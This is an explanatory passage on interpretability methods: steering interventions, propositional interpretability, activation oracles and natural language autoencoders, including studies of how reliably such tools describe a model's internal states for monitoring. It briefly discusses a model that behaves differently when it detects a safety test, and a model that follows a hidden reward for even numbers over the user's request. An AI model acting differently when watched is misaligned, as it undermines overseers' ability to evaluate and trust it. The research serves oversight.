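Munigety also found that the features that responded most selectively to one name tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56. The study covers one small model and few features, so the figure is rough, but it is a reason not to treat a clean activation pattern as a sign of importance. When Munigety reworded the sentences or used new names, the features' effects weakened substantially, even where their activation patterns persisted.

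An intervention can also fail because the researcher made it in the wrong place. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" that became active at the line break, before the model began the line ending in that word. Suppressing these features there and adding one for "green" changed the last word. The same change at other tokens had no effect. A researcher who tried only the other tokens could have concluded that the model doesn't use the features.

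Strong interventions can produce effects that the feature never has in normal use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that it is difficult to find a strength that has a visible effect without ruining the text. To make comparisons fairer, they adjusted each feature until it changed the model's next-word probabilities by the same overall amount. This keeps a feature from looking important only because the researchers pushed it harder, but the altered activation may still be one that no real text would produce.

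The result of even a clean intervention may fit several labels. Suppose researchers find a direction that separates safety tests from ordinary use, and steering along it makes a model behave as it does in tests. They might conclude that the direction represents the model's belief that it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that a direction for artificial-sounding prompts, or for formatting typical of benchmarks, would respond the same way to the same manipulations. Varying these properties separately could rule out some alternatives. For example, an artificial-sounding request from a real customer should activate a direction for artificial prompts but not one for a well-founded belief about being tested. If the direction is active anyway, it may represent artificial prompts, or the model may have mistaken the customer for a tester.

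## Evidence from translating activations into sentences

Even if every label in a feature dictionary were correct, we might not be able to say what a model represents at a given moment. Most labels name a thing or a property, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and a thought contains more than that. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) calls the search for such labels *conceptual interpretability*. It contrasts this with *propositional interpretability*, the search for whole propositions, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large, and for the model's attitude towards them.

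### Propositions and attitudes

Suppose a model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France, and features for both names and both countries become active. The same four features could be active if the text said that Greg lives in France and Anna in Italy, so correct labels don't show which proposition the model represents. With four people in four different countries, there are 24 possible pairings, and even a perfect dictionary of feature labels would leave out the 4.6 bits needed to identify the right one.

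The network may store the pairing somewhere else. Chalmers describes 2024 work by Feng and colleagues, who used one probe to find the names in a text, another to find the countries, and a third to match each name to its country. The third probe relied on the finding that activations belonging together share their values in one part of the activation space. Together, the three probes produced propositions such as *Greg lives in Italy*.

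We also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition. A model that represents that a war has broken out might be treating this as true, aiming at it, or supposing it for the sake of argument. These *propositional attitudes* lead to very different behaviour. Chalmers allows for simpler versions of them, so we needn't first decide whether a model has a mind. He suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70.

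Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a system that lists a model's attitudes as they change. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who has one belief arguably has endless others. Someone who believes that it is raining, for example, arguably also believes that it is raining or Paris is in Peru. He suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, which in a network are those in the activations and not those stored only in the weights. Some propositions might also be impossible to express in English.

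Most methods need a researcher to propose each proposition in advance. For example, researchers have edited a model so that it outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and that people who want to see it should fly there. This is some evidence that they changed a proposition and not just a word, but the edited model still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The researchers also had to choose the Eiffel Tower first, and a log should include propositions that nobody thought to look for. Verbalisers, which are language models trained to describe activations in sentences, might be able to supply those propositions.

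### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a verbaliser that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four language models, starting each time from a copy of the model whose activations it would read. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether the text is positive, and a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the running total $h$ at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

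$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The remaining layers then process the question and the activation together.

The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone it should take. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets. The rest had the oracle predict up to 20 tokens before or after the text that produced the activations. The researchers knew every answer from the text, so these examples work much like anchors, except that they link whole activations to facts about a text instead of linking single features to their contents.

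An oracle could do well on such questions by recovering the text and answering from it. To test whether oracles could also recover information that was not in the text, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people. They then gave each model only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle questions about the activations, such as what this person's favourite food was. The answer was in the model's weights but not in the text. The oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time for the open models, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained copies. The figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35 per cent.

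So oracles can find some information that isn't in the text, but most of these answers were wrong. This may be partly because the activations barely contained the information, since the biography-trained models answered over 80 per cent of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no form. Karvonen and colleagues also note that they didn't train the oracles to express uncertainty, so an oracle will usually answer even when it has little evidence.

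The question can also suggest an answer. If we ask whether a model represents its user as Russian, an oracle might answer yes because that is a plausible reply. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles, though their main method doesn't use questions. They found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10 per cent either way.

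### Into English and back

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder, but uses English text instead of a list of active entries. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation $h$ in place of one token. It writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It receives $z$ but not $h$, and a learned linear map plus a constant shift turns its last activation into an estimate of $h$, written $\text{AR}(z)$.

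Training tries to make the estimate close to the original. The loss is the squared error, averaged over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions the verbaliser might write:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\left[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2\right].$$

The reconstructor learns by regression to predict activations from their descriptions. The verbaliser affects the reconstruction error only through the words it outputs, so it learns by reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with smaller errors more likely.

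This loss does not require the descriptions to be readable, or even related to what the activation represents. In some early runs, the text was garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *supervised warm start*. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise snippets of text and told it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

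A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to this way of writing. If $p(w)$ is the probability it now gives to the next word $w$, and $q(w)$ is the probability it gave after the warm start, the penalty is based on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

This is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the verbaliser now favours words that it would hardly ever have used before.

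The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the score is $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.7$. The warm start alone typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions also became more informative on five tests where the researchers had good reason to expect certain information in the activation. Some gains were small, such as the rise in Claude Opus 4.6's score from 83 to 86 per cent on one classification test.

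An NLA describes a whole activation, which helps us find propositions, because one sentence can state who lives where. But the description doesn't show which part of the activation led to which words. Our team could learn that an activation concerns a train journey from Paris to Lyon and still not know what entry 4,071 contributed.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

To test whether the descriptions relate to the model's behavior, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.6 on the rhyming couplet from the earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model normally ends the second with "rabbit". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had begun the second line.

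The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers used the difference between them, $\Delta$, as a steering direction, adding it only at the line break. When they scaled it to at least half the activation's length, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. They put the success rate at about half, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it did change Claude 3.5 Haiku's when they used the layer where earlier work had located its planning.

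The result links the description to the model's behaviour, but adding a direction derived from the word "mouse" might simply make that word more likely. In a second experiment, the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even number when the user asked for a random odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, which produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did. This experiment avoids the problem with "mouse" because neither edited word names a number.

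Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld draw a weaker conclusion. The direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. As with the direction for being tested, the result would be the same whether the original state was a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output. In Chalmers's terms, the experiment gives some evidence about the proposition and much less about the attitude. The behaviour also varied with small details of the prompt and did not appear to be reproducible through the public version of the model.

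### A description that finds the state but gets it wrong

Šekrst and Geld mainly argue that a sentence can identify an activation while misdescribing it. They imagine an NLA that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right region of activation space from the first clause alone. If so, deleting the second clause leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words move the reconstruction.

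They call the first clause *identifying* and the second *characterising*. This resembles the philosopher Saul Kripke's distinction between fixing what a word refers to and giving its meaning. The length of a certain stick in Paris once fixed what "one metre" referred to, but someone could use the term correctly without having heard of the stick.

The way an NLA computes its score supports their argument. An activation's effect depends on the model's later layers, which are not used in the comparison between $h$ and $\text{AR}(z)$. If two models produced the same activation, and one went on to soften bad news while the other ignored the activation, the same description would get the same score for both.

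This doesn't mean that characterising clauses are usually false, but the developers don't treat the score as proof that they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate that stays about the same throughout training. They recommend reading for themes, because claims about a text's general subject are right more often than specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true.

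They also deleted individual claims and measured the damage to the reconstruction. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, and removing false but related claims did more than removing unrelated ones. The trends were too noisy to show whether any one claim was true. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same order would appear if the damage depended on how close a claim was to the text instead of whether it was true. They add that all the deleted claims were about the text, so the test provides no evidence about claims that describe the model's reasoning.

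The developers have better evidence from checks that don't use the reconstruction score. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

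In another case, the model gave 491 as the answer to a sum although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. A graph of the model's internal features, made with a separate method, showed that an "ends in 91" feature was active while the model read the problem. Either check could have contradicted the NLA's description.

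Šekrst and Geld accept these checks as good practice and propose making them routine. A researcher could edit only the characterising clause and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the clause no support. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the clause predicts. This wouldn't always be enough to separate a belief from a disposition, but it would at least test the part of the description that reconstruction can leave untested.

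### One false claim among nine

Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (draft, October 2026) measures the gap between finding the right activation and describing it truly. Denamganaï calls any description offered for an activation an *account*, and distinguishes *identification*, which is telling which activation an account describes, from *discrimination*, which is telling a true account of an activation from a false account of the same activation. Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) rewards identification but never requires the NLA to compare a true account with a false one.

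The draft also defines how *informative* an account is. If $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations of which account $c$ is true, its informativeness is

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is again bits. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so it has zero bits. An explanation that is true of one activation in 1,024 has ten bits. The total for several independent claims is the sum of their bits. A good explanation should have as many bits as possible while remaining true.

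A reader can identify the right conversation even when some claims in an explanation are false, partly because the explanation can contain more information than the task requires. Suppose an explanation makes nine independent claims, each true of a quarter of all activations. Each claim supplies 2 bits, for a total of 18. Picking out one conversation among 40 requires only about 5.3 bits, so the reader can still do it easily if one of the nine claims is wrong.

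For the experiment, Denamganaï used one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and took one activation from each of 40 conversations. The reader was not a person but the NLA's own reconstructor. It turned each account $c$ into an activation, and the account's score was the cosine similarity between that and the real one:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(\text{AR}(c), h).$$

For identification, the verbaliser's own account competed with eight accounts of other conversations. It won all 320 comparisons.

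To test discrimination, another language model rewrote each account to make one claim false while leaving almost everything else the same. One account made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered version changed "trademark" to "copyright". A judge model checked that each edit had changed the meaning. The original beat the altered version only 60.2 per cent of the time over 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 47.1 to 72.8 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

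The reconstruction may depend weakly on whether the claims are true. When Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without checking that this made a claim false, the original did better than the altered version between 48 and 51 per cent of the time, about what chance would give. But the reconstruction depended mostly on wording. Making one claim false increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Using the account of another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

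The study is small and covers only one NLA, at one token position per conversation. The judge confirmed only 48 per cent of the one-claim edits, which excluded many comparisons. Denamganaï also assumes that the verbaliser's original account is true. Since NLAs often make false claims, some comparisons may have involved two false accounts, which would push the result towards 50 per cent.

The choice of reader also matters. Denamganaï argues that the reconstructor should do better than a person, because it trained with the verbaliser and its score uses the real activation. But cosine similarity may be a poor way to use the reconstructor's output. On the easier task of separating original accounts from ones with superficial changes, cosine similarity was right 53 per cent of the time, while a small probe trained on the same output was right 90 per cent of the time. Nobody has yet tried the probe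 on the one-claim rivals. A person with access to the conversation, however, could see at once whether it was about trademarks or copyright.

The experiment therefore doesn't show how well people would judge NLA descriptions. It is more direct evidence about the training score, which would hardly have changed if the verbaliser had written "copyright" instead. This result fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, although the experiment tests only claims about the text, not claims about what the model believes or intends.

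### Where the lexicon is

An NLA seems to avoid the need for a lexicon, because it produces English from an activation without anyone labelling a feature. But the reconstruction loss can't be what makes "Paris" the right word. Let $\pi$ apply the earlier swap of "Paris" and "Lyon" to every sentence. Suppose the verbaliser writes $\pi(z)$ where it used to write $z$, and a new reconstructor $\text{AR}'$ undoes the swap before reading. Then

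$$\text{AR}'(\pi(z)) = \text{AR}(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))) = \text{AR}(z),$$

and the error is exactly the same. This works for any one-to-one rewriting of sentences, so perfect reconstruction would contribute no bits towards choosing between ordinary English and English with the cities swapped.

The warm start determines that choice, and the penalty then discourages departures from it. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner tested how much the choice matters by training two NLAs that differed only in their warm-start descriptions. One began with plausible descriptions and the other with implausible ones, such as saying that a baking recipe is about dogs. Denamganaï reports final reconstruction scores of 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second. A judge model rated 7.6 per cent of the first NLA's claims as plausible, and 0.7 per cent of the second's.

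Zhang and Turner say "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody knows for certain what the activations represent. Even the better NLA did badly on plausibility. Still, two NLAs with very different descriptions reconstructed the activations almost equally well, so the reconstruction score gave little reason to prefer one to the other.

Most of the lexicon was in place before the warm start, because the verbaliser and the reconstructor are copies of a language model that had already learned from its training texts how people use words such as "Paris", "trademark" and "rabbit". The copies still seem to use these words in roughly the ordinary way, which is why we can read the descriptions. When an outside model reworded the accounts in Denamganaï's study, the median damage was only 2.1 per cent of the distance to another conversation's account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating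 the descriptions into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly. These results make it unlikely that the two copies rely mainly on a private code.

The verbaliser learns facts about the world along with English, and these can get into its descriptions. If it describes an activation as concerning "Paris, the capital of France", the activation may represent that Paris is the capital, or only Paris, with the verbaliser supplying the rest. Denamganaï cites a 2026 study by Millicent Li and colleagues, which found that the descriptions often reflect the verbaliser's own knowledge instead of the other model's. The invented biographies are a better test because an oracle that has never seen them can't fill in Maria Silva's favourite food from memory.

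A verbaliser could save our team from writing 16,384 labels by hand. The pairing of activations with English would then be stored in the verbaliser's weights, learned from human texts, Claude's summaries and, for oracles, a million questions with known answers, rather than from the activations alone. The team would have no table in which to look up entry 4,071 and correct it.
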